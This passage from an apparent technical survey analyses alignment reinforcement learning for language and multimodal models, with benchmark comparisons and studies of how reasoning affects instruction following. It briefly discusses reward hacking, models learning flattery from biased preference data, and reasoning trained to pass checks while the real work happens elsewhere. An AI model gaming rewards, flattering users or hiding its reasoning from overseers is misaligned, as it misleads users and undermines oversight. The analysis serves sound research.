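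The *Nature* paper presents the short run as a workaround for the lack of a reward for writing that is as reliable as the rules used for mathematics and code. A model-based reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, so for tasks like writing, DeepSeek-AI relied on supervised training with human-annotated examples, followed by only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

### Length, style and flattery

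DeepSeek-AI's graph fits a pattern already known from text-only models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) recounts that the quality the reward is meant to measure first rises during training and then falls. *RRM* lists three causes: reward models are limited in size, learn from limited data, and have to score responses unlike those they were trained on.

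GRPO's rescaling can magnify a small bias, just as it magnifies the 0.03 bonuses in Switch-Reasoner. Suppose annotators choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of only 0.2. If one of four equally good rollouts flatters the user, it gets the same advantage as if it were the only correct answer to a mathematics problem. An equally small preference for long answers would have the same effect.

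Developers can at least measure length as a cue and remove it from the data. DeepSeek-AI balanced answer lengths from the start, while the Keye team corrected for length afterwards by using pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter. Neither team reports the correction's separate effect on the length of the trained model's answers, so it is hard to tell how well either method worked.

Another approach changes the reward instead of the data. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces a text-only model's Bradley-Terry score $r$ with

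$$u=\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response. Improving a response from one point below the reference to one point above raises $u$ by 1.00, but a further two points add only 0.26. The model therefore gains little by pushing an already good answer towards whatever the reward model likes most. In the paper's experiments, the standard reward led to worse answers once the model had drifted far from its starting point, and the transformed reward gave significantly better results. The benefit might be smaller with GRPO, whose rescaling enlarges small gaps again when every rollout in a group is already good.

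Style is harder to control than length because it has no simple measure. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that removing obviously persuasive language would do little to make multimodal judges more reliable, since ordinary explanations misled them just as often. Flattery is even harder to control because the annotators who label the comparisons may enjoy it too. The best-known case of flattery came from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

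## Benchmark scores before and after the stage

Developers' most direct evidence that alignment RL works comes from comparing benchmark scores before and after the stage. Kuaishou has published such a comparison for a multimodal model. Alibaba and DeepSeek-AI have published more detailed ones, but for text-only models.

### Keye's results

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* compares two multimodal models, Keye-VL-8B-Preview and a model it labels "Alignment RL". The team tested instruction following with images on MIA-Bench and MM-IFEval, and with text alone on IFEval and LiveBench. The last four rows of the results table cover mathematics problems with pictures and, in LogicVista, visual logic. The team tested these only in thinking mode.

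| Benchmark | Thinking: before | After | Change | Non-thinking: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench | 87.60 | 91.95 | +4.35 | 89.85 | 91.06 | +1.21 |
| MM-IFEval | 56.97 | 63.45 | +6.48 | 56.06 | 62.87 | +6.81 |
| IFEval | 65.80 | 70.98 | +5.18 | 73.75 | 78.37 | +4.62 |
| LiveBench | 59.30 | 64.70 | +5.40 | 53.00 | 61.70 | +8.70 |
| WeMath | 60.76 | 64.95 | +4.19 | | | |
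| MathVerse | 59.77 | 61.17 | +1.40 | | | |
| MathVision | 46.22 | 48.45 | +2.23 | | | |
| LogicVista | 54.81 | 57.27 | +2.46 | | | |

Every score rose, by an average of 2.6 points on the four mathematics and logic benchmarks. The team concludes that the stage strengthens general reasoning as well as instruction following.

The stage hardly narrowed the IFEval gap between answering directly and reasoning first. The preview scored 8.0 points lower when it reasoned first, and the later model scored 7.4 points lower. MM-IFEval has no such gap, so reasoning doesn't reduce compliance with instructions on every test.

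The LiveBench gain is the hardest to interpret because the Keye team doesn't say whether it used the whole benchmark or only the instruction-following part. LiveBench also covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the Qwen team lists it among general tasks. If the Keye team used the whole benchmark, some of the gain may be unrelated to instruction following.

### Which models the table compares

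The baseline can be identified as the finished preview model in the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* because their mathematics and logic scores match to within about 0.2 points. That model had already received alignment training, since the repeated preference optimization at the end of its training covered instruction following and safety.

Keye's table therefore measures, at best, what alignment RL with new prompts and rewards added to a model that had already gone through a round of preference optimization. A model without that earlier round might have gained more.

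It is less clear what the "Alignment RL" model is. It is probably not the released Keye-VL-1.5, because the team reports different scores for that model elsewhere. The released model scores higher on MathVerse (68.7 versus 61.17) and WeMath (67.5 versus 64.95) but lower on MathVision (46.8 versus 48.45).

The team describes its evaluations as "starting from the Keye-VL-8B-preview baseline", and in another experiment it used the preview to test repeated rounds of reasoning RL. It therefore most likely ran alignment RL on the preview. If so, the two models compared share the same pre-training, fine-tuning and reasoning RL, and the difference in their scores mostly reflects alignment RL. But the comparison would then show the effect on an older model, which had less reasoning training than Keye-VL-1.5 had when it reached the alignment stage.

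If the "Alignment RL" model is instead some version of Keye-VL-1.5, the gains could come from other changes made between the preview and version 1.5. The team changed how the model encodes video, extended pre-training to much longer inputs, added fine-tuning data and repeated the reasoning RL.

The closest before-and-after comparison for Keye-VL-1.5 combines scores from two other tables. A version that had finished reasoning RL with hints averages 80.13 on OpenCompass, a set of eight multimodal benchmarks, and the released model averages 79.5. If alignment RL began from that version, it may have lowered the average by about 0.6 points on these benchmarks, which mostly test whether answers are correct.

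That is only a hint, because the team doesn't say that the two are consecutive checkpoints, and scores for the same model vary between the tables. The preview averages 77.4 in both tables, but its HallusionBench score is 67.0 in one and 61.98 in the other.

### How much of the IFEval gain could be chance

IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of a few points rests on a small number of responses. Suppose the score is the share of prompts on which the model meets every constraint, and treat the two models' results as independent. The standard error of the difference in thinking mode is then

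$$\sqrt{\frac{0.658\times 0.342}{541}+\frac{0.7098\times 0.2902}{541}}\approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. The gain of 5.2 points is about 1.8 standard errors, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to +10.7. By the usual convention, this falls just short of ruling out chance.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that a prompt counts as either passed or failed. IFEval scores can also be the share of individual constraints met, and the Keye team doesn't say which it used. The scores themselves make the answer fairly clear:

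| Mode and model | Score | Prompts passed out of 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, before | 65.80 | 356 |
| Thinking, after | 70.98 | 384 |
| Non-thinking, before | 73.75 | 399 |
| Non-thinking, after | 78.37 | 424 |

All four percentages correspond to a whole number of prompts. An arbitrary score with two decimals would do so only about 5% of the time, so four matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The matches also suggest that the team ran each test once, because averages over several runs would usually fall between whole numbers.

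The assumption of independence is wrong, however, and correcting it favours Keye. Both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. What matters is how many prompts changed result. If $b$ prompts went from fail to pass, $c$ went from pass to fail, and $n$ is 541, the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

The net gain in thinking mode is 28 prompts. If 64 improved and 36 got worse, the gain is 2.8 times the standard error of 1.8 points, which would be hard to attribute to chance. If the results were independent, about 235 prompts would have changed, and the formula gives the 2.8-point standard error again. The team hasn't published results for individual prompts, so the true figure is unknown, but two versions of one model probably agree more often than unrelated models would.

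Chance is unlikely to explain gains on all four instruction-following benchmarks in both modes. The smaller gains on mathematics and logic are less certain individually. LogicVista has fewer than 450 questions, so its gain of 2.46 points, with a standard error of up to 3.3 points, is about 11 more correct answers.

None of these estimates covers variation between training runs. The same recipe, run again with different random samples, would produce a somewhat different model. The team reports only one result for the stage, so how much the results would vary between runs is unknown.

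### What the stage's ingredients might have contributed

Alignment RL also rewarded correct answers to its 12,000 mathematics and logic queries, which is largely reasoning RL. So even if the gains are real and the stage as a whole caused them, they don't show that training on instructions and preferences improved the model's reasoning.

The size of the gains fits this explanation. The preview's own reasoning RL had raised its thinking-mode scores by an average of 2.17 points over ten benchmarks, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report*. The 2.6 points from alignment RL look like a continuation of that improvement. To test the claim about general reasoning, the team would have to run the stage without the 12,000 queries, but it doesn't report removing any individual part of the stage.

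Similarly, some of the instruction-following gain could come from practice on familiar constraints, because Keye's hard constraints overlap with those in IFEval. The table doesn't include a test of unfamiliar constraints, such as IFBench. The rise on MM-IFEval is some evidence of wider improvement, and the rise on MIA-Bench makes it unlikely that the model had started satisfying constraints with empty answers.

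The table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the 40,000 new instruction queries. A comparison with the preview after supervised fine-tuning on the same queries would help separate the two.

### Qwen3-32B, stage by stage

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* follows one text-only model, Qwen3-32B, through consecutive stages. It gives scores after reasoning RL, after mode fusion (the supervised fine-tuning that added a non-thinking mode), and after general RL. These are the results in thinking mode, except for ThinkFollow, which involves both modes:

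| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| ThinkFollow | | 88.7 | 98.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

In Arena-Hard, a judge model compares answers to difficult user requests. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. ThinkFollow is Alibaba's own test of mode switching, which places think and no-think flags at random points in a conversation.

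IFEval rose by 12 points between reasoning RL and the finished model, with 5.4 points coming from mode fusion and 6.6 from general RL. Comparing only the first and last columns would make general RL's contribution look nearly twice as large as it was. This mistake is easy to make with other models too, because developers often run a supervised fine-tuning stage like mode fusion between the two kinds of reinforcement learning.

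The Qwen team scores each IFEval prompt as a whole, so the calculation used for Keye also applies. If we cautiously assume independence, the standard error of the gain from general RL is about 2.3 points. The gain is 2.8 times that, so it is better established than Keye's.

Mode switching improved most clearly, with the model going from mishandling about 11 flags in 100 to about 1. This is close to the best case for alignment RL, since a program can easily check whether the model obeyed a flag, and the Qwen team directly rewarded doing so.

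Scores in competition mathematics and programming, however, fell. The AIME score dropped by 1.9 points during mode fusion and 0.5 during general RL. The team averaged 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, and random variation between attempts could produce a standard error of up to 1.2 points in the difference between two such averages. The 0.5-point drop could therefore be due to random variation. The LiveCodeBench score fell by 1.2 points during mode fusion and 1.5 during general RL, and the team mentions no repeated sampling for that benchmark.

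The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and says it accepted the loss for the sake of versatility. Its explanation for the loss is a reasonable guess, but the team reports no experiment that tests it, such as a run of general RL with more mathematics in the mixture.

Two other results suggest that any loss is limited and that the later stages don't inevitably make a model worse at competition mathematics. In non-thinking mode, general RL raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and the IFEval score from 78.4 to 83.2, while LiveCodeBench barely changed (31.1 before, 31.3 after). The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 85.1 on AIME 2024 at the end of reasoning RL and 85.7 as a finished model.

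### DeepSeek-R1's checkpoints

DeepSeek-AI's paper in *Nature* gives scores for DeepSeek-R1, which is also text-only, after each training stage. "Wider fine-tuning" here means the supervised stage that added writing and other general tasks to the reasoning data.

| Benchmark | After cold start | After reasoning RL | After wider fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
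| AlpacaEval 2 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The two reinforcement learning stages mainly improved different benchmarks. Reasoning RL raised AIME by 15 points, left IFEval unchanged and lowered Arena-Hard by almost 4 points. The last stage raised AIME by less than 2 points, IFEval by 5.2, Arena-Hard by 16.7 and AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5.

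DeepSeek-R1's mathematics and programming scores didn't fall in its last stage, unlike Qwen3-32B's, perhaps because most of that stage was still reasoning training. The published scores don't separate this training from the short run with preference rewards at the end, so it is unclear from them whether that run reduced performance.

The very large gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also warrant some caution. A judge model scores both benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model was trained on another model's comparisons. If the judge and that other model both rate the same features highly, such as thoroughness and plenty of headings, training on the comparisons will raise the judge's scores. Some of the 25 points may come from this overlap rather than from answers people would find better.

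IFEval doesn't have this weakness, because programs score it. On that benchmark, the last stage added 5.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.6 for Qwen3-32B, and Keye's alignment RL added 5.2, all in thinking mode. The developers used different data, rewards and starting points, so these similar gains are probably the best evidence in these tables that such a stage makes models follow checkable instructions more often. The evidence that it harms reasoning is much weaker, since it comes mainly from one model and the drops are small.

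### Multimodal models in 2026

Comparing finished multimodal models is a poor substitute for comparing consecutive checkpoints, as StepFun's STEP3-VL-10B illustrates. Like Keye, it uses Qwen3-8B as its language model. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* lists scores of 92.00 on MIA-Bench and 61.87 on MM-IFEval, both within two points of the scores for Keye's "Alignment RL" model in thinking mode.

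On IFEval, however, STEP3-VL-10B scores 82.16, about 11 points more than Keye's model and twice the gain that Keye's table shows for alignment RL. StepFun's preference training used prompts without checkable answers, so there is little reason to credit that stage with the whole difference. Pre-training, fine-tuning, the reasoning RL or the test settings could also be responsible.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* instead compares the multimodal model with Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B, the text-only model it was built on, using only text benchmarks.

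| Benchmark | Text-only model | Multimodal model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 71.5 | 74.2 | +2.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.1 | 82.1 | −7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.3 | 63.2 | −5.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 33.3 | 32.0 | −1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 78.3 | 77.3 | −1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 73.0 | 72.2 | −0.8 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 35.9 | 41.0 | +5.1 |
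| TauBench V2 (customer service with tools) | 42.2 | 42.7 | +0.5 |

These results resemble the trade-off that the Qwen team describes, with better instruction following and worse mathematics, but the loss in mathematics is better supported than the gain in instruction following. NVIDIA ran IFBench once, and with 300 prompts a gain of 2.7 points is about eight prompts, less than one standard error if the results are independent. For AIME it averaged eight runs over 30 problems, and the drop of 7 points is more than twice the standard error from variation between runs.

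More importantly, alignment RL is only a small part of what separates the two models. NVIDIA first attached encoders for images and sound, then ran seven stages of supervised fine-tuning on about 467 billion tokens. Text-only data made up about 6% of the tokens in the first stage that trained on all kinds of input together. The model could easily have lost some of its skill in mathematics during that stage, before any reinforcement learning began. Preference optimization and four reinforcement learning steps followed, and only two of those steps resemble alignment RL.

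NVIDIA had already trained the text-only model with reinforcement learning, so it isn't an unaligned starting point either. NVIDIA then reused some of the same data for the multimodal model's text steps. The gain on IFBench might come from the extra training in those steps, from the supervised data, or from chance.

Scores from the end of supervised fine-tuning, and from just before and after each text step, would show whether the model lost the 7 points on AIME while learning to process visual and audio input, and whether the final text steps restored any of them.

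## Experiments on how reasoning training affects instruction following

A model that reasons might follow instructions less reliably because training changed its weights in a way that makes it obey less often, whether or not it reasons before answering. Writing out its reasoning may also interfere with following instructions, even if the weight changes do not. Comparing benchmark scores from before and after a training stage can't distinguish between these causes. The first calls for different training, while the second may disappear when the assistant answers directly.

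A user might upload the café receipt and ask for the cost per person in at most ten words. To separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of written reasoning, a developer would test the model before and after the training, with and without written reasoning each time. Most experiments run only some of these four tests, and most use text-only models.

### Training on mathematics

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a text-only benchmark of 420 mathematics problems that range from primary school to competition level. Each problem comes with one to three constraints on length, wording, format, or how the response begins and ends. A program checks the constraints, and the main score is the share of prompts on which the response meets all of them. The benchmark scores the correctness of the answer separately.

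The researchers then trained four text-only Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They used supervised fine-tuning on 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, GRPO with a reward for correct answers, or both. In one variant of GRPO, a response also earned a bonus of 0.1 for using the reasoning markers. These are the results for two of the models, in percent:

| Training | 1.5B: constraints met | 1.5B: mathematics | 7B: constraints met | 7B: mathematics |
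|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 1.21 | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.86 | 4.20 | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 7.86 | 12.54 | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| GRPO only | 9.52 | 14.58 | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| GRPO only, with marker bonus | 10.95 | 11.17 | 14.52 | 24.80 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models better at solving problems and worse at following instructions. The evidence is fairly strong for the 7B model. Fine-tuning it on another model's solutions cut the number of fully compliant responses from 67 to 33 out of 420, and reinforcement learning with GRPO alone caused a smaller drop, to 44. In the other three models, GRPO alone reduced the number by only two, four and eight, which could easily be chance.

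A bigger limitation is that the models met all the constraints on only 9% to 16% of prompts before this training, so their instruction following had little room to get worse. They appear to be pre-trained models that had not yet been trained as assistants. DeepSeek-R1, also text-only, already met the constraints on most IFEval prompts before reasoning RL, and its score barely changed during that training.

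Among 23 finished models tested on MathIF, those that solved more problems generally also followed more constraints, the opposite of the pattern in the training runs. Qwen3-14B had the highest constraint score, 50.71%, and solved 71.43% of the problems when they had no constraints. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 9.05% on constraints and solved 46.90% of the problems without them.

The pattern is clearer in two larger models. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, whose developers applied reasoning RL directly to a pre-trained model, solved 65.48% of the unconstrained problems but met all the constraints on only 15.47% of prompts. Qwen3-32B, which had general RL after its reasoning RL, solved 72.62% and met all the constraints on 43.81%. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that training after the reasoning stage strongly affects instruction following.

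### Training on one answer marker

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, started with a model that followed format instructions more reliably. When the prompt asked for the answer after four hash signs, the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used that format in 95.45% of responses. The researchers tested whether training the model on a different format would stop it from following this instruction.

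1. They made two copies of the model and trained both with GRPO on the same primary-school mathematics problems. For one copy, the prompt asked for the answer in a box, and the reward program looked for it there. For the other, both used the four hash signs.
2. They asked each trained copy for each format, which gives four combinations of trained and requested format.
3. A program checked whether the response contained an answer in the requested format, right or wrong. The original model's scores served as the baseline.

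They repeated the experiment with five seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. After training on boxed answers, requests for the hash format had these results:

| Seed | Responses with a hash answer | Change from 95.45% |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 60.12% | −35.33 |
| 84 | 25.62% | −69.83 |
| 85 | 97.95% | +2.50 |
| 86 | 59.51% | −35.94 |
| 87 | 21.08% | −74.37 |

In the four runs that got worse, almost every response without a hash-format answer had a boxed answer instead. The same four runs also got worse under two paraphrases of the request. However, models trained on the hash format still used a box at least 99.55% of the time when asked to.

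The models trained on the boxed format could still do the mathematics. When a second program searched the whole response for the answer, the mismatch between trained and requested formats had almost no effect. A person reading the response would still find €13.80 in it, but software that reads only what follows the hash signs would find nothing. A developer who tests the model only with the boxed format would see an improvement but not the loss in the hash-sign format.

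To check that a model can acquire a format preference from the marker alone, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on the same 7,377 worked solutions, changing only the final marker. Changing the marker reversed the model's preferred format with all three seeds.

The conflict did not occur with seed 85, or when the researchers trained OLMo-2-7B, another text-only model, on JSON or XML instead. OLMo-2-7B started with over 97% compliance, and the mismatch lowered this by less than one percentage point. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model, the formats, and to some extent chance.

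A model can also produce the right marker with the wrong content. On a set of 500 harder problems, one hash-trained model gave 67 responses with the correct value in a box and a wrong value after the hash signs. In one of them, it derived −50 and then reported 50.

Several of the multimodal reward schemes described earlier also require a boxed answer, so the same conflict could arise in those models. But Chang and colleagues didn't test any multimodal models, and they trained for only 100 steps with a single format per run. Varying the requested format during training would give the model an incentive to attend to the request.

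### The same model with and without written reasoning

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the weights fixed and changed only the prompt. They asked text-only models either to answer directly or to reason step by step first, and scored only the answer in both cases. They tested the models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints depend on one another.

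According to its abstract, the study covers 15 models. The researchers report that 13 of 14 models scored lower on IFEval when they reasoned first, and that all of them scored lower on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the largest drop on IFEval, from 75.2 to 59.0. Among the 13 models with IFEval scores in the main results table, the median change was −5.9 points.

Written reasoning lowered some models' scores only slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6 to 90.2 on IFEval, and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2 to 84.3. On ComplexBench, Claude's built-in thinking mode, which Anthropic trained for reasoning, scored higher than a prompt to reason step by step (69.0 against 67.0), but slightly lower than answering directly (69.8). After general RL, Qwen3-32B scored 1.8 points higher on IFEval with thinking than without, whereas Keye's multimodal models scored lower with thinking. The effect of written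 reasoning on instruction following therefore varies, and training the thinking mode well can probably prevent most of the loss.

Li and colleagues also read all 541 IFEval prompts and over 1,000 from ComplexBench to see how reasoning affected the responses. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with awkward wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt mainly when the model planned the content at length and then overlooked a simple constraint, such as a word limit, or when it added potentially helpful content that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

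The researchers tried four remedies:

- Few-shot examples: the prompt includes three or four corrected examples of typical failures.
- Self-reflection: the model reviews its reasoning and answer, then revises the answer if necessary.
- Self-selection: the model decides from the instruction whether to reason.
- Classifier selection: a separate model, trained for each assistant on half of the benchmark prompts, makes that decision.

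The first column of results below is a mean over the 13 models in the results table. The others are for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Method | IFEval, 13 models | IFEval, Llama 70B | ComplexBench, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 85.6 | 66.8 |
| Always reason | 58.2 | 77.3 | 60.2 |
| Few-shot examples | 49.3 | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Self-reflection | 62.4 | 84.3 | 61.9 |
| Self-selection | 57.5 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
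| Classifier selection | 63.1 | 83.2 | 67.8 |

Li and colleagues recommend classifier selection as the most consistent remedy. It recovers most of the loss, but its average on IFEval is still slightly lower than when the model answers directly. If an assistant's users only want it to respect a word limit, turning thinking off would work just as well and use less compute. The classifier is more useful when the requests also include problems that need reasoning, which neither benchmark really tests.

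The self-selection results show why an automatic thinking mode needs training. When the models decided for themselves whether to reason, they recognised most cases where reasoning would help, but also chose to reason in many where it wouldn't. Llama-3.1-70B scored the same on IFEval with self-selection as when it always reasoned, which suggests that it almost always chose to reason.

### Both questions in a multimodal model

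*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) provides multimodal evidence on both questions. It describes Apertus 1.5, a pair of models that take in text, images and audio, from a group led by Swiss research institutions. Before settling on a training recipe, the team fine-tuned experimental 8-billion-parameter models on 7.4 million text and multimodal conversations. One version of the data included reasoning traces, and the other had the same prompts and answers without them. The team trained models on each version with three random seeds.

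When models trained with and without reasoning traces all answered directly, they had the same average score over 16 text benchmarks, but those trained with traces averaged 2.2 points lower on image benchmarks. Instruction following could still have changed without affecting the text average, but that average shows no sign that the training itself did much harm.

Turning thinking on had much larger effects. Compared with the model trained without traces and answering directly, the reasoning model scored 7 to 18 points higher on mathematics and 12 to 14 points lower on IFEval and Multi-IF, a version of IFEval with several turns and languages. Most of that loss occurred because about a quarter of the traces became repetitive and never finished, so it does not necessarily mean the model misunderstood the constraints.

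In this experiment, the damage to instruction following came mainly from reasoning at answer time. The two benchmarks contain only text, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning makes a model worse at following instructions about a picture.

In a later reinforcement learning experiment, Xu and colleagues trained instruction following with thinking off, using 46,390 text-only prompts and an all-or-nothing reward. They cite the two text-only studies above as one reason for turning thinking off. The other reason was that their fine-tuning data had hardly any reasoning traces for such prompts.

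The released models had a different recipe. The team ran two versions of the main reinforcement learning stage, one with thinking off throughout and one with a mixture of both modes, and kept the mixture because it performed better. About 80,000 of its 349,300 prompts were for instruction following, and many of the rest were for mathematics and code. The team also compared other ways of improving the same fine-tuned 8B model. These are its scores with thinking off:

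| Training after fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Preference optimization on stored pairs | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Preference optimization on fresh pairs | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then fresh pairs | 89.6 | 84.5 |

The gain from reinforcement learning shows that a model can train on reasoning and get better at following instructions in the same run, provided some of the prompts reward following instructions. The result for fresh pairs is more surprising because no program checks the constraints. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge picks the best and worst. The Apertus results suggest that the age of the responses may explain much of reinforcement learning's lead over stored pairs in Pyatkin and colleagues' text-only comparison.

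It is less certain whether the best current assistants still follow instructions less well when they reason. The text-only studies in this section, including the 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, cover models from 2025 or earlier. The large loss in Apertus 1.5 comes from an experimental version that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. It shows that the problem can still arise in a model built in 2026, but not that it remains after the full training of a leading product.

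### Why reasoning can get in the way

Apart from unfinished traces, the most popular explanation is the distance between the constraint at the start and the answer at the end, which may be separated by thousands of tokens of reasoning. Fu and colleagues tested this by stopping the reasoning just before the answer and repeating the constraint there. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints on 59.29% of MathIF prompts, up from 43.81%, but solved 63.81% of the problems, down from 70.00%. The reminder clearly helped the model follow constraints, though perhaps partly by making them seem more important.

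Li and colleagues looked for the same effect inside text-only models. When a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token influences the next one. For one layer of the model, the average attention to the constraints while it writes the answer is

$$\beta=\frac{1}{|A|\,|C|}\sum_{t\in A}\sum_{j\in C}a_{t,j}$$

Here $A$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $C$ is the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and $a_{t,j}$ is the attention to token $j$ when the model writes token $t$. In most cases, $\beta$ was lower when the model had reasoned first.

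Attention to each prompt token falls during reasoning partly because the attention weights for each new token must add up to 1. If attention is spread evenly, each token in a 100-token prompt gets about 1/100 at first and about 1/1,000 after 900 tokens of reasoning, even if the model has lost no information from the prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, attention also fell further when reasoning led to a broken constraint than when it helped, which is more informative. This fits the distance explanation but doesn't prove that low attention caused the failures.

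If distance matters, longer reasoning should harm instruction following more, but studies disagree on whether it does. Fu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well as reasoning got longer, while Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation. Problem difficulty may explain some of the difference. Hard mathematics problems lead to longer reasoning, and models also follow constraints less often on them, so reasoning length and failure to follow instructions can be correlated without one causing the other.

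Two of the MathIF experiments avoid this confusion by changing the length directly. In one, the researchers repeatedly forced a small text-only model to continue reasoning about the same easy problems, and it met fewer constraints. In the other, they trained that model with different limits on the length of a rollout:

| Longest rollout in training | Constraints met | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
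| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

The difference between the shortest and longest limits is 20 prompts out of 420, which is suggestive at best. Length probably does some harm in models that reason for thousands of tokens, but much less in the shorter step-by-step answers that many of Li and colleagues' models would have written.

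### Should the hidden reasoning obey too?

Unlike the experiments above, which tested instructions about the answer, *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions about the reasoning itself, such as reasoning only in French, in fewer than 80 words, or without commas. The benchmark has 300 text-only questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each paired with one of six types of instruction. A program or a language detector checks whether the reasoning follows the instruction.

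The researchers tested six open models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3. On average, the models' hidden reasoning followed the instruction in 15.6% of cases. When they were asked to write their reasoning in the visible response instead, compliance was 57.3%. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, reached 25.0% in its hidden reasoning (just below 25% according to the abstract) and 78.7% in the visible response.

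Compliance varied widely between instructions, which the averages don't show. No model reasoned in JSON or in capital letters when asked, but all of them followed the language instruction at least 27% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 always followed it, perhaps because its training included a language reward. The low scores for other instructions are probably due more to what developers chose to reward than to any inability of the models.

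Compliance was also lower on problem sets where the models were less accurate. Kwon and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.784 between accuracy and compliance, which remained positive after they adjusted for length. However, each model's correlation is based on only five problem sets, so the exact figure is unreliable.

The researchers argue that a model's reasoning should follow instructions because this would give users more control and make the model easier to audit. A user who doesn't read English could check the reasoning in another language, and a program could verify steps written as JSON. They also hope that closer control would discourage shortcuts such as reward hacking. These are decent arguments for following instructions about language, length and structure when someone will read the reasoning.

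The reasons for training a model's reasoning to follow instructions are weaker when nobody will read the reasoning. The researchers left out closed models because, as of October 2025, the interfaces to those models did not provide the full reasoning. Users of such an assistant couldn't tell whether its reasoning was tidy, or benefit if it was. Training the reasoning to look tidy could also make it less useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer, if the model learned to write text that passes the check while working out the answer elsewhere.

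There is some evidence that training for instruction following can also reduce accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning traces edited to follow instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Longer training raised compliance to 44% but cut accuracy to 68%. They attribute the loss to overfitting on a small dataset that differed from the test questions, so better data might prevent it.

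An assistant could sensibly apply instructions only to its answer unless the user mentions the reasoning. If a user asks about a receipt and says "Just the number, nothing else", the model could still work through the receipt in its reasoning block, as long as it replies only "€13.80". A request to reason in French would apply to the reasoning block, so a reward program would have to check the language there. A software cut-off like Qwen3's is an easier way to limit the length of the reasoning than training the model to obey a limit.

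## Experiments on combining and ordering the objectives

A user asks whether the café lunch was expensive and wants the answer in at most 20 words. Of four rollouts, the first and third keep to the limit but are curt, while the second and fourth are more helpful but too long. A program scores them 1, 0, 1 and 0 for keeping to the limit, and a reward model scores them 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. The developer has to combine the two sets of scores into one advantage per rollout.

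| Rollout | Constraint | Preference | Advantage if added | Advantage if preference is tripled, then added | Advantage if normalized separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.78 | −1.37 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.78 | +1.37 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | +1.18 | −0.34 | +0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.18 | +0.34 | −0.22 |

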